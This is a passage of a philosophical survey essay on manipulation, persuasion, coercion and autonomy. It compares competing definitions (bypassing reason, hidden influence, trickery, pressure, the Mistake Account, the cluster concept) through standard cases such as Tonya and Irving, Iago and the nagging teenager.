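# Manipulation and autonomy: how others control our choices, and how to detect and resist it

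## What do manipulation, persuasion and autonomy mean?

Manipulation is influence that gets people to think, feel or act as someone else wishes, without honestly giving them reasons and without openly forcing them. People use the word for guilt trips within families, sales techniques, political propaganda and, more recently, the design of websites and social media feeds. Calling an influence manipulative is usually a criticism, and the most common explanation of what is wrong with manipulation is that it interferes with autonomy, a person's government of her own life. Philosophers disagree about how to define both terms and how closely they are connected.

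Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with two imaginary people. Tonya plans to do Y, and Irving wants her to do X instead. He has tried reasoning with her without success, and he is unwilling to use force or coercion. He could still make her feel guilty for preferring Y, exaggerate the advantages of X and play down its drawbacks, or nag her until she gives in. He could make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his, which many people now call gaslighting. Or he could make it clear that he will sulk and be unpleasant if she does Y, a mild form of emotional blackmail.

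Irving is the influencer, the agent who tries to change someone's choice, belief or feeling, and Tonya is the target. Most people would call all five tactics manipulation, but the list only reflects how people ordinarily talk, and a good theory might correct it. Whether a tactic is manipulative also depends on the details. If Y is seriously immoral, perhaps Irving isn't manipulating Tonya when he makes her feel guilty for wanting to do it.

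### Persuasion, coercion and deception

We can see what is distinctive about Irving's tactics by holding the goal fixed and varying the method. Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, uses the example of getting someone to read a novel. One person might praise its prose and social commentary, threaten to hurt the other if he doesn't read it, deceive him into reading it though he is bound to dislike it, or hypnotise him. He reads the novel in every case, but only the praise seems to leave the decision fully his own.

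Praise of that kind is rational persuasion, because the influencer offers what he sincerely takes to be good reasons. The encyclopedia article *Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) gives the example of Rick, a charity worker who asks Valerie for a donation by pointing out what he believes are her moral reasons to help people in need. Rick could be mistaken about those reasons and still be persuading her rationally. Rational persuasion can also go beyond neutral facts. Pugh allows that a doctor may argue hard with a patient who refuses a life-saving injection because it will sting a little. The doctor challenges the patient's values by giving him reasons to reconsider them.

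Now suppose Cody stops Valerie and demands her money or her life. This is coercion, influence by force or by a threat so serious that the target has no reasonable alternative. The word "reasonable" matters because people under coercion nearly always have some alternative, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Manipulation* (2025). Someone ordered to pay a fine or go to jail can choose jail, and Valerie could refuse and die. Plain force is the limiting case because it requires no decision from the target. A surgical team can strap a protesting patient to the bed and operate without changing his mind. Coercion also tends to be open, because a threat that the target doesn't notice won't move her. Irving's threat to sulk is open too, but it isn't coercion on this definition, because Tonya can reasonably put up with a sulking friend.

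Deception is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. Lying is narrower, because a lie requires a statement that the speaker does not believe. Sunstein describes someone who sells a house to a naïve buyer by stressing that it has needed no repairs for ten years, when it will clearly need plenty in the next six months. The seller has deceived the buyer even if everything the seller said was true.

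Deception and manipulation overlap, but they aren't the same. Irving deceives Tonya if he knowingly exaggerates the merits of X, but he can also manipulate her by nagging her all week without telling her anything false. There may also be deception without manipulation. In an example Todd adapts from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, a man at a fork in the road sends travellers who want to go to Pinsk to Minsk instead, perhaps because he gets a dollar for every car that ends up there. He clearly deceives them, but Todd's intuition is that he doesn't manipulate them.

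Manipulation, then, is roughly influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. This description is incomplete, because plenty of harmless behaviour also falls between persuasion and coercion. Someone who wears cologne on a date, for example, hopes to be attractive without offering any argument for it, and few would accuse him of manipulation. Philosophers have tried to distinguish manipulation from harmless influence by its use of trickery, its use of pressure, or the way it bypasses the target's reasoning, but none of these proposals has won general agreement.

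### Two questions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation names two questions that recur in the debate: the identification question (which influences are manipulative?) and the evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?).

Sunstein thinks we should define manipulation first and then judge whether it is wrong. In one of his examples, a father wants his adult child to visit him in a remote part of California. He brings up the years he spent raising the child, which weren't always much fun for him, and adds that he may not live a lot longer. Someone could think the father is being manipulative but has done nothing wrong. If "manipulative" were instead a word like "cruel", with a verdict built into its meaning, nobody could decide whether the father manipulates his child without also judging him. Sunstein resists this view because some manipulative acts seem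 good, such as manipulating one's spouse to reduce a serious risk to her health.

Still, an answer to one question limits the answers to the other. Suppose someone defines manipulation as all influence except rational persuasion and coercion, and also claims that manipulation is always wrong. Then wearing the cologne is wrong, and so is every other form of influence except rational persuasion and perhaps coercion. Hardly anyone would accept this, so at least one of the two claims must be rejected.

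The usual way to soften the second claim is to say that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it, though other reasons can outweigh that one. Noggle illustrates this by changing the story so that Tonya is a terrorist in custody who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is the interrogator who needs to know where it is. If he saves many lives by manipulating her into telling him, most people would say that he acted rightly. They can say this and still hold that there was a moral reason against what he did. Because of that reason, Irving should have used an innocent method if he could have learned the location just as surely that way.

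Another view is that manipulation is only *prima facie* wrong, meaning that there is a presumption against it which some situations cancel completely. If the bomb cancels the presumption, Irving has no moral reason to prefer the innocent method. The two views can also be combined. Perhaps a footballer's feint, or a play that works on its audience's emotions, isn't wrong at all, while manipulation outside such settings is always pro tanto wrong. Writers don't use these labels uniformly. When Todd calls manipulation prima facie wrong, he means that a manipulator needs an excuse or a justification, which is compatible with either view. Some philosophers reject the starting point. Shlomo Cohen (2025) argues that manipulation is often morally bad but not inherently so.

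### Autonomy

The word "autonomy" joins the Greek words for "self" and "law". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, the Greeks applied it to self-governing city-states, and it became a common description of people only in the European Enlightenment. Immanuel Kant used it to mean a rational will's capacity to give itself the moral law. Most recent work on manipulation concerns the less lofty idea of personal autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own motives and reasons, even if one does so badly.

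Autonomy differs from freedom, at least as many philosophers use the terms. Freedom concerns whether people can do what they want, and autonomy concerns whether the wants that move them are really theirs. A prisoner may know exactly what she wants and be unable to do any of it. After Irving's successful guilt trip, Tonya can still do either X or Y, but her choice of X may express his will rather than her own.

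The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides self-rule into two components. The first is the capacity to reflect, to choose, and to act on desires that are in some sense one's own. The second is independence, which means deliberating and choosing without being manipulated by others. Someone can lack either while keeping the other. Pugh describes Jane, a drug addict who knows that her habit is wrecking the career and family she cares about and feels alienated from her own action each time she takes the drug. Nobody is controlling Jane, yet she isn't governing herself. Tonya's case is roughly the reverse, since her ability to reflect is intact and the problem is how Irving is using it.

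John Christman, who wrote the Stanford entry on autonomy, treats the capacity for self-rule as more basic than independence from outside influence. No one is independent of all outside influence, so we need an account of self-rule to know which kinds of independence it requires. If he is right, we can't conclude that Tonya lost any autonomy just because she was under Irving's influence. We'd also have to know what sort of influence it was.

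Autonomy can also belong to a single choice (local autonomy) or to a whole life (global autonomy). An addicted smoker may run her life largely as she sees fit but have no control over her smoking. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin thinks the concept properly applies only to whole lives, because it sounds odd to say that people switch in and out of autonomy from one hour to the next. Pugh doesn't find it odd. If a doctor explains one procedure thoroughly and another hardly at all, only the patient's agreement to the first is autonomous. The distinction matters for judging how much damage Irving does. One guilt trip affects one decision, but if he teaches Tonya to distrust her own judgement generally, he may affect most of her later decisions.

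In debates about free will, "manipulation" usually means the wholesale programming or reprogramming of a person's values and desires, for example by brainwashing or direct interference with the brain. In a typical case, which Todd recounts, neuroscientists secretly implant a chip in a man called Jones and use it to give him whatever desires they like. Philosophers use cases of this kind, called global manipulation, to test theories of what makes a desire someone's own. Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, uses "ordinary manipulation" for tactics like flattery, misdirection and nagging, which need no special equipment and leave most of the target's mind as it was. Few people have investigated how the two kinds of manipulation are related. If the chip takes away all of Jones's freedom, it is fair to ask whether a guilt trip takes away a little of its target's.

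### Why consent made manipulation a problem for medicine

Some of the first sustained philosophical work on ordinary manipulation came from medical ethics, because consent changes what other people may do. A surgeon who cuts into a patient commits a serious wrong unless the patient has consented. So it matters a great deal whether consent is valid, and consent obtained by trickery or pressure seems defective.

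For most of the history of medicine this question hardly came up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* quotes ancient Greek medical writings, attributed to Hippocrates, that advise doctors to "conceal most things from the patient". The term "informed consent" dates only from 1957, according to a historical article also titled *Informed Consent*, and serious discussion of it began around 1972. During the 1970s respect for autonomy became the leading justification for requiring consent. Protecting patients' health could not fully justify this requirement, because doctors are expected to comply even when competent adults refuse treatment that would plainly benefit them, as Jehovah's Witnesses sometimes do when they refuse blood.

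In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, written with Nancy King, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) worked out what this justification requires. They say a patient acts autonomously when he acts intentionally, with understanding, and free of controlling influences. The third condition led them to manipulation. In one of their examples, a physician makes it clear that he will be upset if the patient doesn't take a drug. The patient is intimidated and agrees, not because he is convinced that taking it is the best course, but because agreeing seems likely to improve his relationship with the doctor. The physician hasn't persuaded him, and hasn't coerced him either, since the patient could have refused without overwhelming difficulty. Faden and Beauchamp call this manipulation, and they distinguish three kinds, which work on the target's options, his information, or his psychology.

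Medical ethicists now widely accept that manipulation can invalidate consent, but they agree much less about which influences count as manipulation. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when they hear that 90 per cent survive it than when they hear that 10 per cent die. A surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other, but does she manipulate the patient if she deliberately picks the version that favours the operation? What about a doctor who places the hopeful news at both the start and the end of a grim prognosis? No one decides free of all influence, so *The concept of voluntary consent*, by Nelson and colleagues, requires only "substantial" freedom from controlling influences, which leaves open how much is enough. Pugh points out that if the standard for autonomous choice is too high, doctors will override people whose decisions deserve respect, and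 if it is too low, they will defer to harmful decisions that were never really the patient's own.

Medical consent rules also protect some refusals that aren't autonomous. Suppose a competent adult refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time to correct him. His refusal isn't autonomous, because it rests on a mistake, but current medical practice still forbids strapping him down and operating. Some philosophers think that practice is wrong. Others conclude that consent protects something besides autonomous choice, such as a person's authority over his own body. If it does, a doctor who manipulates a patient into agreeing to treatment may wrong him in more than one way.

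Faden and Beauchamp helped to establish an approach that classes manipulation, coercion and deception as controlling influences and rational persuasion as harmless. Pugh's main complaint is that this approach never adequately explains what separates the two groups. Calling the first group "controlling" is not enough, because someone who gives up a career to care for a dying parent may feel that love leaves her no choice, yet her decision can be as autonomous as any she makes.

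## What makes an influence manipulation and not persuasion?

Philosophers usually test definitions of manipulation on the same few examples. Suppose a cinema flashes "Drink Coke" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience buys more Coke. (Subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work this well in reality.) A father makes his daughter feel so guilty about a holiday that she cancels it. A teenager nags his parents for a new phone until they buy one. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago poses as Othello's friend while convincing him that his faithful wife has betrayed him. Most people would call all four of these manipulation.

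Some influences don't work by argument, yet few people would call them manipulative. Examples are a graphic picture on a cigarette packet of what smoking does to the body, and the best suit an applicant wears to an interview. A good definition of manipulation would include the advertisement, the guilt trip, the nagging and Iago's scheme, exclude the cigarette warning and the suit, and explain the difference.

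### Influence that bypasses reason

In 1974 Lawrence Stern described manipulation as subverting or bypassing a person's rational or moral capacities. Some version of this idea is still the most popular account, according to Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025). The idea is appealing because rational persuasion works through the target's reasoning, and manipulation is supposed to be something else.

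Taken literally, "bypassing" deliberation means producing behaviour with no input from it. The Coke advertisement does this, and a trick described by the philosopher Eric Cave more or less does too. In Cave's example, a man gets out of seeing a play by triggering his companion's compulsion to check the stove when they are halfway to the theatre. But the literal definition excludes nearly all the other examples. The daughter thinks about her holiday, and her guilt is one of the things she weighs. The parents know that they are making a decision. Othello reasons a great deal, though from false evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation points out that none of the everyday tactics Irving might use on Tonya would count as bypassing in this sense.

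We could loosen the definition and say that manipulators bypass *rational* deliberation by introducing non-rational influences. Joseph Raz similarly wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Guilt trips and nagging would then count as manipulation, but so would the graphic warning on a cigarette packet and the suit worn to a job interview, because the picture may tell a smoker nothing new and a suit worn once is poor evidence of what the applicant is usually like.

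If every influence besides argument were manipulation, most conversation would be manipulative. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen (2025) gives the examples of smiling at a clerk and patting a discouraged colleague on the shoulder, but the problem also arises in speech. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a taunt, and the listener works out which from cues that aren't arguments, such as tone of voice. Cohen concludes that rational persuasion and other kinds of influence are so interwoven that we can't diagnose manipulation by contrasting the two.

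It seems that emotions can be rational too. Fear is a sensible response to lung cancer, so the warning may be a kind of rational persuasion. But then we need to know which appeals to emotion are rational and which are manipulative, and this is nearly the question we began with.

### Hidden influence and hidden intentions

A more promising suggestion is that manipulators get past *conscious* reasoning by escaping notice. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily notice. On this view, manipulators, unlike coercers, leave the target's options alone and covertly exploit weaknesses in how she chooses among them.

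A message can be manipulative even when it is in plain sight. Susser and colleagues discuss a message that Uber showed drivers who tried to log off, telling them, for example, that they were $10 away from making $330. Drivers could read it but might not notice that the target was arbitrary, or that the message played on a common tendency to keep going until one reaches a goal.

This definition fits several of the test cases. Moviegoers don't know about the Coke message, and Othello doesn't know what Iago is doing to him. The warning, by contrast, is in plain view, and interviewers know why applicants dress up. It would also explain why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, because people can't reflect critically on an influence they haven't noticed.

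Guilt trips and nagging don't have to be hidden to work, and nagging would hardly work if nobody noticed it. Barnhill describes a guilt trip in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*. Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and her father Mike thinks she should save the money. He spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, and she cancels. Janice may understand exactly what her father is doing and still feel guilty enough to give in.

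An older example from Joel Rudinow involves even less secrecy. Jones is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife sets out to seduce him. He accuses her of doing it only to keep him at home, and she immediately admits it. If Jones stays, he does so knowing her method and her purpose, but Rudinow and Barnhill both regard the case as manipulation.

According to Werner (2024) in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, those who think manipulation must be hidden respond by classing open influences as either coercion or persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons. The teenager's case fits neither label. It isn't persuasion, because he ran out of reasons on the first day, and it isn't coercion, because his parents could reasonably put up with another week of his behavior.

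Radim Belohrad instead places the secrecy in the manipulator's intentions. People who know that someone is influencing them may still lower their guard if they mistake what he is after. Othello knows that Iago is advising him, but not that Iago wants to ruin him. Gregory Whitfield's version requires methods that obscure the influencer's intentions and make them deniable. Gorin, in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, gives an unusually pure example. Carlos, who has had a worrying performance review, tells his boss that her recent work was brilliant. He believes it, and she has heard it from plenty of others. But he would have said it even if he didn't believe it, and his only motive is to get into her good graces. She is mistaken only about why he is praising her work.

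But Jones's wife states her intention outright, and everyone in the house knows what the teenager wants. Whitfield replies that a manipulator needs only plausible deniability. The teenager seems to have none, and this doesn't seem to make his nagging any less manipulative. Concealing one's aims is also normal. Cohen notes that no general norm requires people to disclose their intentions, so keeping quiet about them often deceives nobody.

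### Manipulating with good arguments

Secrecy seemed important because it can stop people from reasoning properly. But Gorin argues that a manipulator may not need to interfere with anyone's reasoning. In his best-known case, Jacques believes that life has meaning only if God exists, and that he would have no reason to live a meaningless life. He believes in God, so he wants to live. His cousin James will inherit money when Jacques dies. James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, intending him to lose his faith and kill himself. Jacques reflects on the arguments for some time, accepts them, and kills himself.

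In Gorin's view, James manipulates Jacques without bypassing his reason. On a narrow understanding of subversion, James doesn't subvert Jacques's reason either. He doesn't frighten Jacques, rush him or exploit a bias, so he isn't interfering with how Jacques thinks. Jacques's thinking also still serves his own beliefs and values, since his conclusion follows from them. But someone could object that reason should guide us to what we *really* have reason to do, and that atheism isn't a good reason for suicide. On this broader understanding, James does subvert Jacques's reason.

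To meet this objection, Gorin adds a second case. A man plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months. Until then, he gives her sound arguments, sensible advice and claims she can easily check, all to win her trust. She ends up with the beliefs she would have if she were ideally informed and rational. If she later found the plan in his diary, she could fairly say that he had been manipulating her all along.

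How convincing these cases are depends on how much we think motives matter. If a well-meaning teacher who knew nothing of Jacques's views about suicide gave him the same arguments, Jacques would reason in the same way and reach the same conclusion, but nobody would accuse the teacher of manipulation. So if James manipulates Jacques, it is because of something about James, not anything that happens in Jacques's mind. Anyone who finds that hard to accept can say instead that James uses persuasion for a wicked purpose. The usual definition of rational persuasion doesn't settle which description is right. James may sincerely think he is offering good reasons to give up belief in God, but he need not think they are good reasons to die, and he is trying to bring about Jacques's death.

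Gorin's own proposal is that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Cohen quotes the definition that he published in 2018, on which deliberate, non-coercive influence is manipulative if it meets any one of four conditions:

- The influencer believes that the target lacks sufficient reason to do what he wants.
- He believes that she has sufficient reason, but that reason isn't what motivates him.
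- Her reason does motivate him, but he deliberately gets her to act for some other reason.
- He uses means that don't reliably track reasons, such as framing effects or background music.

James meets at most the second condition, because his motive is the inheritance. In related accounts, Massimo Renzo describes manipulation as interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, and Michael Klenk describes it as influencing people without regard for whether the method reveals reasons to them.

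Cohen objects that the condition about unreliable means brings back the pat on the shoulder and, presumably, the interview suit. He also thinks the conditions about motives are too broad. Suppose Dina asks David whether she should go to a party, and he truthfully tells her that she would make useful contacts there. He is really hoping that she will bring her friend, whom he wants to date. Cohen doesn't think that David manipulates her. But he thinks David does manipulate her if she is attracted to him and he seeks her out to give her the same advice. Gorin's definition doesn't mention who began the conversation or who is attracted to whom. Cohen concludes that we must already have some grasp of what manipulation is to know when an ulterior motive matters.

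### Manipulation as trickery

Most manipulators are less scrupulous about arguments than James. Claudia Mills (1995) wrote that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", and knows that they are bad. Dowding and Oprea's conditions for honest persuasion similarly rule out appeals to reasons the persuader doesn't accept. Mills's account fits Iago very well, but not someone who leaves cigarettes where a recovering smoker will find them, because, as Gorin observes, that person isn't offering any reasons.

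In a 1996 paper, Robert Noggle extended the idea from reasons to other states of mind. He compared the mind to a machine with three levers, for belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the matter at hand. Desires should agree with what the person believes she has reason to do. Emotions should make the most important features of a situation stand out, so an emotion that draws excessive attention to something trivial is faulty. On his account, a person acts manipulatively by trying to move someone's levers away from these settings.

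Noggle's account separates the guilt trip from the smoking warning, which the accounts based on bypassing or secrecy could not do satisfactorily. The picture on the packet works through fear, but the danger is real, and a smoker who has stopped thinking about it may need a jolt. Noggle called this kind of influence "non-rational counselling". Mike, by contrast, makes Janice feel far more guilt than a holiday deserves. In Barnhill's contrasting case, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and Mike spends the weekend telling her that it was wrong and that she should return it. She feels just as guilty, but the guilt now fits what she did, so Mike isn't manipulating her.

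Barnhill makes the same point about desires with another pair of examples. The smell of fresh cookies is an acceptable motive for buying cookies but a poor one for buying a house. So a baker who puts a warm tray by the open window is not manipulating passers-by, but someone who bakes cookies before showing a house to buyers is manipulating them.

Barnhill accepts the core of Noggle's account but thinks it counts too much as manipulation. If Mike secretly gives Janice ecstasy to make her agreeable, he worsens her state of mind, but drugging someone isn't manipulation, so Barnhill requires the influence to be direct. She also imagines a political adviser who tells a president that tough-looking policies, including an invasion, will get him re-elected. The president acts far more selfishly than he should, but the adviser has only given him information. Barnhill therefore adds that manipulators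 make people fall short of ideals in ways that typically aren't in the victim's self-interest, or probably aren't in the present case. She excludes lying and intimidation separately, and concedes that readers may find this ad hoc.

Cohen doubts that the target of manipulation has to fall short of any standard. He describes a beggar who studies passers-by and follows one family until they enter a shop selling expensive chocolates. With his hand in his pocket and his children watching, the father gives. He often gives to charity, wants to set his children an example, and has no reason to regret his generosity. Even so, the beggar has skilfully manoeuvred him. Cohen also thinks that someone can "rub in" deserved guilt in a manipulative way. If he is right, checking whether the target ends up with a fitting emotion isn't enough, because how the influencer produced it also matters.

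The interview suit raises the opposite problem. It gives the interviewer a better impression than the evidence warrants, so strictly it moves her away from the ideal. We could allow the suit by requiring only that impressions be acceptable by ordinary social standards. But then much of what counts as manipulation would depend on convention, which is hard to put into a definition.

### Faulty by whose standard?

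If the guilt trip is manipulative because Janice's guilt is excessive, we need to know what makes guilt excessive. The standard could be Mike's judgment, Janice's judgment, or a fact that both of them might get wrong.

Noggle argued in his 1996 paper that whether an influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own standard of what is appropriate. He doubted that there is always an objective answer to whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. If the target's standard settled the matter, influencers who didn't know it could never tell whether they were manipulating her. He also wanted manipulation to parallel lying, which depends on what the speaker believes. Noggle accepted the surprising consequence that a racist who stirs up racial fear doesn't act manipulatively if he sincerely thinks the fear is appropriate.

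Werner illustrates the problem with the influencer's standard by imagining a man called Egon, who is convinced that other people are in their ideal condition whenever they serve his interests. Egon constantly lies, flatters and plays on emotions, but he never moves anyone away from what he considers ideal for them, so by this standard he never manipulates anyone. Egon is an extreme case, but plenty of people have self-serving ideas about what is good for others. By this standard, the more self-serving their ideas are, the less manipulative their behaviour is, when surely it should be the other way round.

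Under this standard, innocent behaviour can also count as manipulation. In another of Werner's examples, a racist school principal believes that a student from an oppressed group would be better off uneducated. One day, out of professional habit, he treats her with respect and helps her to learn. His own beliefs imply that he has led her astray, so we would have to say that he manipulated her.

Noggle admitted that outsiders would find it hard to apply the influencer's standard, but hoped that people would use it to examine their own intentions. Werner argues that it gives too little guidance even for that. Someone who wants to avoid manipulating a friend has to ask what is ideal for him, but answer according to her own convictions. She may learn little about what is good for him if she imagines herself in his place with all her own values, but if she takes on all of his, she is no longer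 using her own standard.

The alternatives also have problems. If the target's standard decided what counts as manipulation, exploiting the guilt of someone who feels guilty too easily would not be manipulation, because she would think her guilt appropriate. Jason Hanna defends an objective standard, which handles the Egon case easily. But it implies that one person might manipulate another by encouraging an attitude that both sincerely believe, after serious reflection, to be right. Noggle later suggested using the influencer's standard to judge individuals and an objective one to judge public policies. Werner replies that this would leave two notions of manipulation with no clear link between them. He finds mixed standards more promising, though he admits that they make the account much more complicated.

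### Manipulation as pressure

The nagging teenager makes it unpleasant to refuse, but he isn't tricking anybody, so no choice of standard helps much with his case. Some philosophers have modelled manipulation on this kind of pressure. Faden and Beauchamp's easily upset physician, for example, makes refusal awkward without making it unreasonable. Joel Feinberg ranked ways of getting people to act by how much force they involve, with physical compulsion and coercion towards one end, enticement and simple requests at the other, and manipulation and persuasion in between. This suggests that manipulation is pressure too weak to be coercion but stronger than any in rational persuasion.

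Pressure explains the nagging and, at least partly, guilt trips, since guilt is uncomfortable and giving in relieves it. It doesn't explain the Coke advertisement or Iago, who exploits Othello's trust and jealousy. Most of the philosophers in question can accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they mostly claim only that *some* manipulation consists of pressure. But then pressure can't define manipulation in general.

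Cohen also denies that coercion always involves more pressure than manipulation. Suppose a gang member threatens to beat a man up unless he hands over his shoes, and a millionaire who likes to toy with people offers the same man a million dollars for them. Most people would call the threat coercive and the offer, at worst, manipulative. But the man might well find the offer harder to resist, so the strength of an influence doesn't tell us which kind it is.

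### Joining tricks and pressure

The obvious solution is to define manipulation as any one of several kinds of influence. In 1978 Rudinow proposed that people attempt to manipulate someone when they try to influence her behaviour by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only if the influencer aims it at a weakness that he thinks will leave the target unable to resist, so his final definition mentions only deception and playing on a supposed weakness. Jones's wife fits this definition without deceiving anyone, because she counts on his being unable to turn her down.

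Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases than defining it as just one of them, but it doesn't explain why we use one word for two such different things. Patricia Greenspan suggested that manipulation is partly deception and partly coercion, and many manipulators do use both. Someone applying peer pressure may exaggerate how much the group will disapprove. But peer pressure can also work without exaggeration, and misdirection can work without pressure, so manipulation doesn't have to involve both.

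Noggle's 2025 book offers a more ambitious solution, the Mistake Account, according to which all ordinary manipulation works by inducing a mistake. This is easy to see when the manipulator uses trickery, because a false belief or an excessive fear is a mistake. It is harder to show that people also make a mistake when they give in to manipulative pressure. Noggle's argument for this goes roughly as follows.

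Suppose that Tonya prefers Y, and Irving threatens to sulk unless she does X. If his sulking would be so dreadful that X became her best choice, Irving has changed what it is rational for her to do, as people do when they offer a good enough price or make a serious threat. Noggle thinks that manipulative pressure instead uses incentives too small to make X the best option, or penalties too mild to be coercive. Tonya would therefore be right to put up with the sulking and do Y. If she gives in, she chooses what she herself judges to be the worse option to escape an unpleasant evening. This is akrasia, acting against one's own judgement of what is best, as people do when they give in to temptation. Akrasia is a mistake in choosing, as a false belief is a mistake in thinking, so Irving induces a mistake whether he tricks Tonya or pressures her.

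The argument depends on the claim that manipulative pressure only works through akrasia, which is acting against your own better judgment. Cohen rejects that claim, and one of his counterexamples comes from Barnhill. A couple are discussing a camping trip that one of them doesn't want to go on, and the other calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer. The reluctant parent now judges, correctly, that going camping is better than disappointing them. The partner's move looks plainly manipulative, but the parent isn't acting against their better judgment, and giving in may even be wise.

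In another of Cohen's cases, someone who always agonises over decisions is wavering between two options, and everyone can see that she will end up choosing the better one. A friend, worried that this option will disappear, badgers her until she shouts that she will take it. The friend has pressured her into the right choice. Cohen adds that it is often healthy to be a little swayable, because other people sometimes see things they can't yet explain, and a person who never yielded to social pressure would be hard to live with.

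Noggle could answer the camping example with a distinction that Barnhill draws. She says the partner manipulates the *situation*, so that going becomes the best response, whereas someone who manipulates a *person* gets a response that isn't ideal. Barnhill offers no single account of both and sets the camping trip aside. Cohen thinks we can no longer set such cases aside, because so much recent discussion concerns nudges, and nudges change the target's surroundings. He is right that the restriction would be a real loss, but perhaps Noggle can accept it, because arranging someone's options so that complying is her best choice does seem different from getting her to choose badly.

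Nagging is a more serious test, because it is one of the cases that akrasia was supposed to explain. Some parents, at the end of a long day, give in to a teenager's nagging for a phone, though they know they shouldn't. Others calmly decide that they would rather buy the phone than put up with another month of nagging. On Noggle's account, only the first group of parents are successfully manipulated, though the teenagers in both groups did the same thing. We could say that the teenagers in the second group *tried* to manipulate their parents and got the phone another way, but it isn't obvious that they were trying to make their parents act against their own judgement. They may simply have wanted the phone. Noggle's claim about akrasia may well be true of much manipulative pressure, but Cohen's cases give good reason to doubt that it applies to all of it.

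### Perhaps there is no definition

Given so many counterexamples, some philosophers suspect that manipulation can't be precisely defined. Felicia Ackerman (1995) listed features that people associate with manipulation, such as deceptiveness, shrewdness, pressure, ulterior motives and playing on non-rational impulses. She argued that no single feature is necessary or sufficient, and that we can't say exactly which combinations are enough.

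Cohen develops this into a theory of manipulation as a cluster concept, which applies when enough of a set of features are present, though no single feature is required. He thinks a metaphor unites these features. We call an influence manipulative when it strikes us as operating a person as though she were a mechanism. This impression is stronger the more of these features the influence has: an intention to influence her mechanically, getting into her head, exploiting her vulnerabilities, a lack of openness, effects she doesn't want, and a departure from what people would expect in the situation. These features mostly come in degrees, so manipulation does too, and it has no sharp boundary.

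The metaphor suits several cases that fit the definitions poorly. James knows which belief keeps Jacques alive and removes it, as one might remove a part from an engine. The beggar studies the father until he knows what will move him. By contrast, Cohen describes a grumpy man who knows the way but answers "No clue!" when a stranger asks for directions. The lie leaves the stranger with a false belief, but the man gives no thought to how the stranger's mind works and has no plans for him. Cohen doesn't think the man manipulates him. The interview suit, too, is just what everyone expects an applicant to wear.

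A cluster concept is more flexible than a definition, but this makes disagreements harder to settle. If two people disagree about whether a harsh smoking warning is manipulative, one can point to the fear it exploits and the other to its openness, and Cohen's list doesn't specify how much each feature counts. With Noggle's account, they would at least know to argue about whether the fear is out of proportion to the danger. In later work, Anne Barnhill recommends a practical approach for many purposes, which is to identify the feature that prompted the complaint of manipulation and ask whether influence of that sort is objectionable. For similar reasons, Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is good enough for the law.

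The table compares common judgement about the six cases with what each account implies.

| Account | Subliminal advert | Guilt trip | Nagging | Smoking warning | Interview suit | Iago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Common judgement* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Bypasses deliberation entirely | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Any non-rational influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
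| Hidden influence | Yes | Not if open | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden intention | Yes | Not if open | No | No | No | Yes |
| Trickery | Yes | If the guilt is excessive | No | Only if the fear is excessive | Unclear | Yes |
| Pressure | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deception or playing on a weakness | Yes | Yes | If it targets a weakness | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Inducing a mistake | Yes | If the guilt is excessive or she gives in akratically | If the parents give in akratically | Only if the fear is excessive | Unclear | Yes |
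| Cluster concept | Clearly | To some degree | To some degree | Barely | Barely | Clearly |

Accounts based only on the method of influence, such as its secrecy or force, give definite answers, but several are wrong. The accounts based on trickery and mistakes come closer to common judgement, but many of their answers depend on whether the guilt or fear fits the facts, or whether the parents gave in against their own judgement. An observer who hears everything Mike says to Janice may therefore be unable to tell whether he is manipulating her, unless the observer also knows what she has done.

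## Must a manipulator intend to manipulate?

In Barnhill's story of the cancelled holiday, Mike thinks that Janice *ought* to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents, so he isn't trying to give her an emotion he considers excessive. Most people would still say that he is manipulating her, even though the thought has probably never crossed his mind.

People rarely describe their own behaviour as manipulation, so a sensible definition can't require them to. It might still require that they intend to lead the target astray, or only that they want her to do something, or it might not require them to want anything. Whether an algorithm can manipulate anyone depends on which of these definitions is right.

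### Leading someone astray

On Noggle's 1996 account, a manipulator must intend to move the target away from what he himself considers ideal for her. By that standard, Mike doesn't manipulate Janice.

Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, argues that manipulators usually don't aim to make people choose thoughtlessly. For example, the manager of a school cafeteria puts the healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it because he wants them to eat more salad. If they choose it thoughtlessly, that is only a side effect of his plan. Klenk adds that a manager who wanted the pupils to choose thoughtlessly would seem no more manipulative.

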